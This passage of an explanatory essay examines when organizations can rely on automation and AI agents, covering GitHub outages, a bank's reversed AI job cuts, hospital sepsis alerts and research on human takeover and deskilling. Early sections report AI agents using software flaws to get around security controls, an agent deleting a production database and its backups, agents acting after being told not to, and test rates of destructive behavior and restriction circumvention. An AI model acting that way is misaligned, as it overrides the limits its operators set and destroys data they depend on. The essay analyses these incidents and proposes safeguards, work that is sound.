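Hochstein's argument starts from Ashby's law. A controller that can deal with many kinds of trouble has to be complex, and that complexity makes its behavior hard to predict. This does little harm while the system is working normally, but it makes failures harder to understand. He cites the crashes of Air France 447 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in which unexpected behavior by automated controls, not AI agents, played a part.

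More recently, OpenAI described at a security conference how its agents had caused incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had used previously unknown software flaws to get around security controls while pursuing their goals. Engineers can work together because they know roughly what their colleagues will do. Hochstein doubts that more capable agents will become predictable in the same way.

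The evidence supports parts of this story. The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident during tasks they were failing, and an agent that does this has less reason to call for help. Abdelwahab says agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse, though he gives no figures. The PocketOS agent did damage before anyone knew there was a problem, but it did so with one bad command during routine work, not through a series of failed repairs during an outage.

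Hochstein gives no date or frequency. If enough companies let agents repair their systems, an incident like the one he describes will almost certainly happen somewhere, so one example would be weak evidence about whether agents are a good choice. To judge that, we would need to compare how often such incidents happen with how many failures agents fix, including some that people would have made worse.

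### Fewer permissions and better models

Proponents of the capability view can reply that a company controls what its agents may do. Amazon's read-only agent, for example, could not have caused Hochstein's incident. But a company that limits its agents to read-only access gives up automatic repair.

A compromise is to let agents take only actions that people can undo. Railway's 48-hour delay does this for deletions. A company could also require an agent to call someone after two failed attempts at a repair, which would address Hochstein's worry about repeated failures. These limits have to be in the systems the agent acts on, because an agent that finds another token can get around a rule that exists only in its instructions. They also have gaps, because nobody can take back an email to a customer, and a dozen small changes can leave a system in a state that nobody understands, even if each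 change is reversible.

The other reply is that newer models are less reckless. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's test results, compares Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, with the newer Mythos Preview. In coding tests that supplied the start of the model's response, Opus 4.6 behaved destructively 40% to 48% of the time and Mythos Preview 18% to 25%. In another test, the rate of total failure was 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These tests put models in situations where they are likely to misbehave, so the rates in ordinary work should be far lower. In Anthropic's monitoring, Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses.

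That is a large improvement in a short time, but companies also use agents more as the agents improve. At a rate of 0.01%, ten million responses would include 1,000 circumventions, and the harm would depend on what the agent could access in the worst few cases.

### Incident data that could decide between them

Public records can't yet show who is right. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that tracks AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in its PocketOS entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports that the agent deleted all the backups and caused significant data loss, although Railway later recovered the data. *Poll*, a post on the programmer Herb Sutter's blog, lists other problems that people at many companies have described to him, such as agents that deleted live data or acted after someone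 had told them not to. These sources show that such things happen, but not how often, because nobody counts the times agents did the right thing.

Companies that let agents make repairs could keep more useful records. For every incident, including those the agent resolved alone, they would need to record:

- each change the agent made, and whether the service got better or worse afterwards;
- when the agent first called a person, and whether it had already changed anything;
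- whether the team had seen this kind of fault before;
- which model the agent used and what it had permission to do;
- how long the service took to recover, and how many customers the failure affected.

A company could then compare agents that can make repairs with agents that can only investigate and advise, by randomly assigning half of its incidents to each. The results would support the capability view if agents allowed to make repairs made fewer incidents worse with each new model and usually called for help before doing harm. Hochstein would be right to worry if, on unfamiliar faults, these agents usually made changes before calling anyone and those incidents took longer to fix than similar ones that people handled from the start.

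Serious failures are rare, so measuring how often they happen would take a lot of data. If an agent handles *n* incidents and makes none of them worse, the company can be 95% confident only that the agent's true rate of making incidents worse is below about 3/*n*. After 300 such incidents, the rate could still be close to 1%. Unfamiliar faults matter most, and a company that meets 20 of them a year would need 15 years to see 300. Companies could collect the data faster by pooling their records, or by planting faults in copies of their systems and checking whether the agent calls for help before it changes anything.

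## Can an organization see overload coming?

An agent that reliably asks for help can still add to an overload, because somebody has to answer its requests. Managers who notice early that their people and machines are nearing capacity can call for help or postpone less urgent work. But the figures they usually watch, such as the share of contacts answered on time, give little warning, because they can stay perfect until the service reaches capacity.

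Suppose a service can handle 1,000 contacts an hour.

| Contacts per hour | Answered on time | Margin | Time to clear a backlog of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | All | 20% | 30 minutes |
| 950 | All | 5% | 2 hours |
| 1,050 | Fewer each hour | None | Never (the backlog grows by 50 an hour) |

As demand rises from 800 to 950 contacts an hour, the service loses three-quarters of its spare capacity, but its reported results look the same. Another 100 contacts an hour put demand above capacity. After eight hours at that rate, 400 people are waiting, and the next caller will wait 24 minutes.

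Real contacts come in bunches, so some callers wait even when average demand is below 1,000. In a team of five, every small rush lengthens waits. In a pool of several hundred people, somebody is nearly always free, so waits stay short until almost no spare capacity is left. A company that merges small teams into one large pool becomes more efficient but loses the early warning that longer waits provided. Staff and software can also keep results normal for a while by working harder, as in decompensation.

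An overall failure rate can also hide frequent failures in one type of request. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where programmers store code and work on it together, used to have this problem when monitoring pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) explains that it now counts failures to merge, review and comment separately, because the many requests that only read data could mask them. If 95% of requests only read data and all succeed, while half of the 5% that try to change something fail, the overall failure rate is only 2.5%.

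### Signs of a shrinking margin

Organizations can watch several other things, most of which they already record somewhere.

| Indicator | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining margin | How much more demand the service can take | Planned capacity may include people who are sick or machines that are offline |
| Escalation rate | The automation is meeting more cases it can't handle | It stays flat if the automation handles strange cases wrongly but confidently |
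| Age of the oldest waiting case | One type of case is stuck, even if the average wait is short | Staff may close old cases without solving them |
| Overtime and borrowed staff | The normal team can't cover the work | Unpaid extra work doesn't appear in the records |
| Retries and repeat calls | First attempts are failing | A software bug can cause retries when there is plenty of capacity |
| Informal workarounds | The official process no longer fits the work | People hide workarounds that break the rules |
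| Slower recovery from small disturbances | The margin is shrinking, even if nobody can measure it | Recovery also slows for harmless reasons |

Remaining margin is the most direct of these, but a service has a separate margin for each resource it needs, and the smallest one matters most. The city's phone line could run out of staff or phone lines, or reach its AI supplier's limit on the number of conversations. In software the scarce resource is easy to miss. *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, a post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, gives an example. A program may have a fixed number of threads, each of which handles one request at a time. If another system responds slowly, every thread ends up waiting for it. The program can then accept no more work, but its processor is almost idle, so anyone watching only the processor will think there is room to spare. This happened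 at Slack, the workplace messaging company, in 2021.

Retries grow slowly at first and then very fast. If a share *f* of attempts fails and everybody keeps trying until they succeed, each original request produces on average

1 / (1 − *f*)

attempts. A failure rate of 10% adds only 11% to traffic, but a rate of 50% doubles it and 90% multiplies it by ten. A manager should therefore count the people who need something separately from the number of times they ask. If the number of requests rises and the number of people doesn't, the service is creating its own demand.

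Overtime and workarounds are harder to count but often appear sooner. A manager can track the rising effort that the stress-strain model predicts by dividing total staff time, including overtime and help from other teams, by the number of solved cases. An increase from 10 to 13 minutes per case would be a warning even if customers noticed nothing.

### Critical slowing down

Slow recovery is a warning sign with a mathematical theory behind it, which ecologists and climate scientists use to look for approaching collapses. It applies to systems with a tipping point, past which they no longer return to their normal state. Let *x* be a system's distance from normal after a small disturbance. Close to normal, the distance usually shrinks as

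*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ e^(−*λt*),

where *x*₀ is the size of the disturbance and *λ* is the strength of whatever pulls the system back. As the system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, that pull weakens and *λ* falls toward zero. If *λ* drops from 0.7 to 0.07 per hour, the time the system needs to recover halfway rises from one hour to ten.

Researchers can look for this without causing any disturbances, because small random ones happen all the time. They measure the system at regular intervals, and each measurement is roughly *a* times the previous one plus some new noise, where *a* gets closer to 1 as recovery slows. Successive measurements become more alike. The swings also get wider, since the variance is

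*σ*² / (1 − *a*²),

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise. If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, although the disturbances are no bigger than before.

The theory has worked in the laboratory. In 2012 Annelies Veraart and colleagues exposed a population of cyanobacteria to increasing light stress and diluted it from time to time. The population recovered more slowly from dilution as it approached collapse.

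An ordinary queue has no tipping point of this kind, because it starts to shrink as soon as demand drops below capacity. But it recovers more slowly the closer demand is to capacity. A backlog of *B* contacts takes *B* / (*C* − *D*) hours to clear, where *C* is hourly capacity and *D* is hourly demand, which is why the same backlog took 30 minutes at 800 contacts an hour and two hours at 950. Retries can add a tipping point, because a short overload can produce so many repeat requests that the service stays overloaded after the original surge has passed.

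The city could record how long its phone line takes to get back to normal after each Monday morning rush, and compare rushes of similar size. If recovery used to take 20 minutes and now takes an hour, somebody should find out why.

False alarms are likely because recovery also slows when a team has several new members or the calls are harder that week. Suppose a collapse is near in one week out of 100, and slow recovery appears in 80% of those weeks and in 10% of ordinary ones. Over 100 weeks the city can expect 0.8 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones, so only about one alarm in 13 is right. That is accurate enough to justify asking two clerks to stand by, but not shutting down a service. Looking back at past collapses makes the method seem more reliable than it is. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings warned in 2012 that systems that collapse purely by chance often show the same patterns beforehand.

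The method also misses some collapses. A sudden shock such as the warehouse fire can overwhelm a service that had plenty of margin an hour earlier. Some limits are hard caps, so a program that accepts at most 500 connections may work as well with 500 as with 50, then refuse the next one. If demand grows quickly, the service may reach its limit before anybody has seen enough small disturbances to notice a trend.

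### Commonwealth Bank's count of avoided calls

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. But the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

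In August the bank reversed the decision and apologized. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months.

Both sides may have been right about the calls. The number of avoided calls is an estimate of how many calls staff would have received without the bot, minus the number they did receive. If the bot handles 2,000 calls a week and customers make 5,000 more for some other reason, staff get 3,000 more than before.

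Even if the bank's figure was accurate, it seems too small to justify the cuts. If each person spends 25 hours a week on calls and each call takes six minutes, one person handles 250 calls a week, and 2,000 calls are the work of eight people. For 2,000 calls to fill 45 jobs, each would have to take about 34 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons to think it needed fewer people, but the one it gave was the call reduction.

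The overtime and the team leaders answering phones were better evidence about the margin, because they came from the people still doing the work. The union's description deserves some caution because it was a party to the dispute, but the bank's reversal supports it. The union also says it took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank repeatedly refused to be open about its call volumes. The phone service didn't collapse, as far as is publicly known, and the bank changed course within weeks. If it hadn't, the 45 people would have left and the extra calls would have gone to colleagues already working overtime.

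### GitHub's growing agent traffic

GitHub's managers saw an overload coming. In October 2025 the company started work on a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. An April update (GitHub, 2026) explained that by February 2026 it was clear the company had to design for thirty times its current scale. The main reason was that programmers had been relying much more heavily on AI agents since the second half of December. One pull request can involve storage, permissions, search, notifications and several other systems, so the growth put pressure on all of them at once.

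It continued through the summer. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that the number of commits, or saved changes to code, went from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion. At that pace a percentage margin sounds safer than it is. If demand doubles every *T* months, a component with capacity *C* and current demand *D* reaches its limit after

*T* × log₂(*C*/*D*) months.

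If demand doubles every four months, a 20% margin lasts less than six weeks and a 5% margin about nine days. GitHub now sometimes describes spare capacity as time remaining. In August it moved a third of the jobs off one busy cluster of machines, and estimated that this added three months of headroom.

But the forecast covered GitHub as a whole, and its outages began in particular components. In one outage that GitHub described, from early February, new versions of two popular programs were making more than ten times as many requests to read data as before, and the load grew gradually as people installed them. On Saturday, February 7, engineers cut how long GitHub kept stored copies of users' settings from 12 hours to two, so that a new AI model would reach customers faster. Weekend traffic is low, so everything looked normal, and the alarms weren't detailed enough to show the problem building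 up. On Monday, traffic rose to its usual peak, many more people updated their programs, and GitHub released another model. Together these overwhelmed a database that handles logins. Engineers soon found the change to the stored settings, but took much longer to work out why the load from read requests kept rising.

The trigger on August 6 was even more ordinary, an update to an internal GitHub service that briefly took some of its running copies offline. The service was already so close to its limits that the remaining copies couldn't handle the load, and the failure spread for hours. The new version itself wasn't at fault. In the example with a capacity of 1,000 contacts an hour, a routine update that cuts capacity by 10% does no harm when demand is 800 but causes a growing backlog at 950. In *GitHub has another tough day* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), Hochstein calls the outage a brittle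 collapse.

On August 17, traffic to GitHub reached a new peak, and one program did not get the extra copies it needed. GitHub's software adds copies automatically when the load rises, but it was monitoring that program and not its sidecar, a helper program that could handle only a limited number of requests at once, according to GitHub's incident report (2026). Requests backed up, the machines that distribute traffic reached their own limits, and about 20% of requests to the website failed at the peak. Most services recovered in about three hours. One login service took more than seven because a bug in the programming tool VS Code made the tool repeat failed requests, which raised traffic to the service from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000.

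After the outage, GitHub began reviewing its lower-priority processor and memory alerts to find components that could fail in a sudden spike. It hasn't said that anyone ignored such alerts beforehand. They might not have helped, since the sidecar had reached its limit on simultaneous requests, which a processor alert can miss. In July, GitHub had a clearer case of an alert that didn't lead to a repair, though it wasn't an overload. A security certificate expired and disrupted the machines that run automated jobs. GitHub (2026) reports that there had been an automated alert and that a replacement certificate already existed, but somebody had to install it by hand.

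Agents contributed to these outages mainly by creating demand. GitHub doesn't attribute any of the outages to an agent's mistake, and the components that ran out of capacity were ordinary software.

Seeing the growth early also didn't give GitHub enough time. It installed as much hardware as the power supply in its data centers allowed while moving its traffic to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The move was risky too, and GitHub paused it for about a month after an incident on May 21, according to its June report (GitHub, 2026). A month with few incidents isn't good evidence that the danger has passed, since GitHub had only two in September but eight in October.

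### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating it early saves lives. In 2020 many American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from medical records and alerts staff when the estimate passes a threshold. It was a statistical prediction model, not an AI agent, so it could interrupt nurses with alerts but could not treat patients.

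*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts a sepsis model generated around the time of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
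| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the third week after the first case, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Anyone watching only the number of patients would have thought the hospitals were getting less busy. The total number of alerts didn't give an early warning either, because it was slightly below normal one week after the first case. The share of patients with an alert was already rising by then, but this was ambiguous because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with patients who were sicker on average.

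The increase averaged about 17 alerts a day per hospital, but hospitals differed. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals, while the change varied more among the smaller ones. Nurses were also dealing with a new disease. At the University of Michigan, they reported that the alerts had become untenable, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital switched off the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

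The alerts could have reflected errors in the model or simply more sick people. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes them as spurious, because COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model relied on. Wong, Cao and colleagues are more cautious. They didn't measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that sicker patients could explain the higher share of alerts. One of them, Karandeep Singh, also co-wrote the letter and headed the committee that switched the model off. Which explanation was right made little immediate difference to the nurses, since even correct alerts are useless when nobody has time to respond. But it matters for judging the committee's decision, because if many of the alerts were right, switching them off may have delayed treatment for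 some patients. Nobody has shown whether it did.

Monitoring has since become more common in hospitals. In a 2024 survey analyzed by ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, 79% of hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, but only 58% said they did so for all or most. The survey doesn't show how often they checked, or whether they would notice a change within three weeks.

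The models have improved as well. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits and found it more accurate than the original at all four health systems. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, or roughly three to seven false alarms for each correct one. More than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

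### Who had the warnings and who could act

In all three cases, somebody had useful information before the decision changed or the service failed. At the bank, it was the staff who answered the phones and the team leaders who had to help them. Senior managers based the job cuts on the number of avoided calls, which doesn't measure how stretched the remaining staff are. The staff's information reached senior managers through a union and a tribunal, a slow way to deliver a warning about overload.

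At GitHub, senior managers knew how fast the total was growing, but the limits that mattered were in the settings of individual programs. Hochstein points out that the team running each service also sets the rules for when to add capacity. Few team members are experts in such rules, and they can properly check them only by testing the service under heavy load. In February, each piece of information looked harmless by itself, and the danger came from the combination. An AI agent that investigates every weak signal, as Tane proposes, might have connected the rising read load with the change to the stored settings. It would have helped the bank less, because people there had already noticed the problem and managers had relied on a different number.

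Michigan's nurses had an advantage over the bank's staff because a committee was responsible for the model and had the authority to switch it off, and doing so was quick and easy to reverse. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that such committees make it easy for staff to report concerns, and then tell them what happened as a result. Committees should also watch for changes in the patients, the equipment and the model's accuracy, since staff on one ward may not see a pattern that affects the whole hospital.

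A hospital can have a committee for its AI and still have nobody monitoring it. In ONC's data, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI had a committee or task force to evaluate it, but 74% held more than one group or person accountable, and a quarter named four. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* and found that when responsibility was shared, often nobody did the work. Most of the experts could describe a model that had failed, and nearly always somebody had found out by chance. One recalled a hospital laboratory system, apparently without AI, that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The interviews can't show how common this is, because Owens and colleagues found the experts partly through personal contacts. But the national survey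 also suggests that some hospitals are losing track of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share that didn't know who had developed theirs rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

Owens and colleagues also suggest that a hospital has some incentive not to look for harm, because it may not be liable for harm it never knew about. Managers who have promised savings from automation could be similarly reluctant to ask about overtime.

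An organization can avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance how to respond to each sign and who may act on it. The city could let its supervisor call in clerks without asking permission whenever seven of her ten people are busy, or whenever the share of calls that the AI service passes on rises from 5% to 8%. She would sometimes call in clerks who turned out not to be needed, and the permit office and whoever pays for the clerks' time would have to accept that.

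## Can people take over when the automation fails?

Even if a supervisor calls in extra clerks in time, the clerks must still be able to do what the automation could not. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people less prepared for this, and researchers have since tested the idea on pilots, nurses, doctors and students. A wrong answer from the automation can mislead people who would have got the case right by themselves. People who have been watching the automation instead of doing the work may not know what is going on. After months or years of relying on automation, they may have lost the skill to do the work themselves.

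The city's phone line could have all of these problems. A clerk who sees the label "odor complaint" may pay less attention when the caller mentions oxygen. If the AI service transfers a call halfway through, the clerk may not know what it has already told the caller. Newer staff may never have handled a call without the AI's suggestions. Each problem needs its own remedy, since practice in answering calls won't help a clerk who sees no reason to doubt the label.

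### Misled by a wrong suggestion

Some of the earliest good evidence comes from flight planning. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for steering a flight around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten drew each route themselves, and the computer filled in details such as fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits, such as no turbulence, and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them. For the last ten, the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

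All the pilots worked through the same four cases. In one, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers deliberately chose weather that the program handled badly. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it recommended a route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. In another case, its advice was good because it accounted for winds that some pilots never looked up.

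| Tool | Chose the dangerous route | Worked out routes on both sides of those storms | Missed the faster route in the other case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot draws every route | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Computer suggests a route on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Computer suggests a route automatically | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Automatic suggestions saved pilots from a detour that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, but they also seem to have led some pilots toward the storms. The groups were small, however, and even if the tools made no difference, a gap as wide as one in ten versus four in ten would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

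The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their reasoning is more informative than the counts. Nine of the ten who received automatic suggestions made the effort to compare routes on both sides of the storms. But several drew a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast near the end of it, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then chose the computer's route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Drawing a route by hand made pilots zoom in on each leg, which let them see how close it came to a storm.

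*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* combines the 30 pilots with 27 airline dispatchers. It reports that a suggestion made early in people's own analysis changes both how they see the situation and which plan they choose. Rechecking the computer's plan may not help much if that plan has already shaped what the person looks for.

Three decades later, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods tested AI predictions on a much larger group, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They did well if they rated emergencies high and the other cases low. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

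*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A drop of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured how well people distinguished emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI, people rate emergencies three points higher than other patients. The best predictions would widen that gap to almost five points, while the worst would reduce it to about zero or reverse it, so that people worried more about the patients who were fine.

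The algorithm often performed poorly on cases that participants found easy without it. Participants using the algorithm could have done better than either alone, but misleading predictions led them to get even these cases wrong.

Adding explanatory notes to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the notes pointed to data that contradicted it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away", according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Explanations can also do harm. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which people without medical training judged images of skin conditions with AI help. Explanations written by a language model improved their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI's diagnosis was right and reduced it by 21.1% when the diagnosis was wrong.

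A hospital that looked only at average performance could easily miss the danger. If predictions improved performance by 60% in nine cases out of ten and reduced it by 108% in the tenth, average performance would still be 43% better than without AI. These proportions are invented, but the tenth case could be an emergency that the algorithm handles badly.

The nurse experiment is limited because most participants were undergraduates, nobody had to treat a patient, and only 12 were licensed nurses, too few to show how much experience helps. But qualified doctors can be misled too. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites an experiment in which physicians received advice while interpreting chest X-rays. Wrong advice made them less accurate whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. This suggests that part of the problem is how people use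 advice in general.

### Out of touch with the situation

People can also have trouble when the automation stops and gives them no advice. They then need situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or also took on later stages, such as choosing and carrying out an action.

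They ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to calculate how closely the ranking matched people's results. If there are no ties, a value of 0.5 means the more automated of two designs does better in three comparisons out of four.

| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 |
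| Performance by hand after the automation fails | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine work and worse performance after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analyzing information to selecting actions. For the city, a service that shows a clerk similar calls from the past hour analyzes information, while one that decides which form to open selects an action. Because the measure uses ranks, it doesn't show how much worse people did.

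Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used anybody other than students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, tested how well people worked by hand after the automation failed, and it found no significant difference between degrees of automation. One experiment can easily miss a real effect, but this was the only one of the 18 to test experts after a failure, so it is hard to call the effect well established among them.

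Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own experiment with licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale simulator. As the researchers automated more of the procedures, the operators' situation awareness improved by a large amount, and their routine performance didn't change. This contradicts the claim that automation always makes people less aware of what is happening. But the operators didn't have to take over after a failure, so the experiment can't show that they would have coped with one.

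The evidence is also divided on whether drivers of partly automated cars look away from the road much more, according to Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

Organizations choosing whom to keep in reserve can't assume that borrowed staff will cope as well as professionals who work with the system every day. A clerk borrowed from the permit office for an afternoon is more like a student with a few hours of training than like a licensed operator.

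### Eighteen aviation incidents and accidents

Real failures are often harder to recognize than laboratory ones, in which the automation usually stops suddenly. Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-examined eighteen aviation incidents and accidents step by step, recording how the automation had helped or hindered the crew. The automation was conventional flight software, not AI agents. Woods lists their findings, several of which explain why the crews found it so hard to take over.

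- One automated system can hide a fault in another. If it also compensates for that fault, the aircraft may be in an unusual and difficult state by the time anybody notices.
- Systems meant to protect against failures can themselves fail. A missed warning delays the crew's diagnosis, and a false one can lead them to do the wrong thing.
- Automated systems can share hidden connections, so a backup that looks independent may fail for the same reason as the system it backs up.
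- Crews may not know which system controls what, and the automation may change its own settings without making that clear.

The crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam in 2009, which didn't involve AI, shows how one automated system can hide another's fault. During the approach, a faulty altimeter reading made the automatic throttle reduce the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The autopilot raised the nose to keep the plane on its descent path, which concealed the loss of thrust while the plane slowed until it was close to stalling. When the stall warning sounded, the plane was less than 500 feet above the ground. The pilots couldn't recover, and nine people died.

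When a crew struggles to change the automation's settings, this can lead to what the researchers call "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control", in which the pilot suddenly takes over many tasks with little time left. Suppose a fault would cause a crash in 100 seconds. If the automation masks it for 70 seconds and the crew needs 20 to work out what is wrong, they have ten seconds to act. With an alarm 30 seconds earlier, an equally skilled crew would have 40.

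A person in charge could step in earlier, but that can also cause problems. Dekker and Woods studied this dilemma in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They prepared controllers, pilots and dispatchers to work under proposed rules that would let pilots choose more of their own paths and leave controllers to manage exceptions. A controller who steps in early may disrupt a flight that would have been fine without help, but one who waits for clear evidence of a problem has less time to solve it.

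The eighteen events can't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers studied only flights where something went wrong. In *Aircraft automation and human performance*, Hörhager (2025) analyzed 496 incidents from a NASA reporting system. This sample is much larger but also excludes uneventful flights. Hörhager notes that accident rates have fallen and most pilots view automation favorably, although it can increase their mental workload in critical situations.

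Crews were also central to resolving the problems in the eighteen events, often by changing which automated systems were on and what each one controlled. So a crew that takes over needs to know the automation well and be able to fly by hand. Staff who take over from several AI agents would need similar knowledge, including how to stop one agent without disrupting the others.

### Losing the skill

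The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centers began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures performed without AI in the three months before the centers adopted it and the three months after.

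Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the drop. The centers also became busier, performing 1,382 procedures in the later period including those with AI, and hurried doctors may miss more. Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI in the earlier period. Either the AI didn't help or something besides the doctors' skill had changed, such as the mix of patients.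 Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors might instead have become used to waiting for the AI's highlight, a habit that could be easier to reverse.

Randomized trials give stronger evidence about learning a skill in the first place. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students and gave some of them access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Another group, whose version gave hints prepared with teachers' help, did 127% better in practice and about the same on the exam.

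Adults at work can also learn less when they use AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one scored 67%. But some who asked the assistant for explanations of the code as well as answers did well.

AI can also help people learn. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's study of 5,172 customer support agents is the closest of these to the city's phone line. With AI suggestions, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. As Liu and colleagues recount, agents with AI performed about as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. When the suggestions sometimes went offline, agents who had used them still worked faster than they had before the AI arrived, so they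 had learned something they could use without it. However, the agents read the suggestions and wrote to customers themselves, and they might have learned less if the AI had handled the easy conversations alone. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

Experienced people may have too few chances to practice. At an aviation meeting covered by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member complained that airlines expect pilots to rescue a malfunctioning aircraft by flying it manually, yet normally require them to use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing. The audience member added that airlines have few or no procedures for keeping up pilots' manual skills. People may also stop practicing by choice. In the Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Alva Taylor and Rob Shumsky suggest that this risk is high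 with AI that is generally reliable but inconsistent, because it works well enough for people to stop thinking but they still need the skill when it fails.

### Joint activity testing

Organizations would like to find these problems before they put a system into use. Woods's colleagues at Ohio State began developing a method called joint activity testing in 2020, and the nurse experiment is their largest example. A test goes roughly like this:

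1. Experts choose a range of difficult cases, including some that the AI handles well, some it handles poorly and some in between.
2. People work on these cases with and without the AI.
3. The researchers compare the joint results at each level of AI performance, without averaging them all together.

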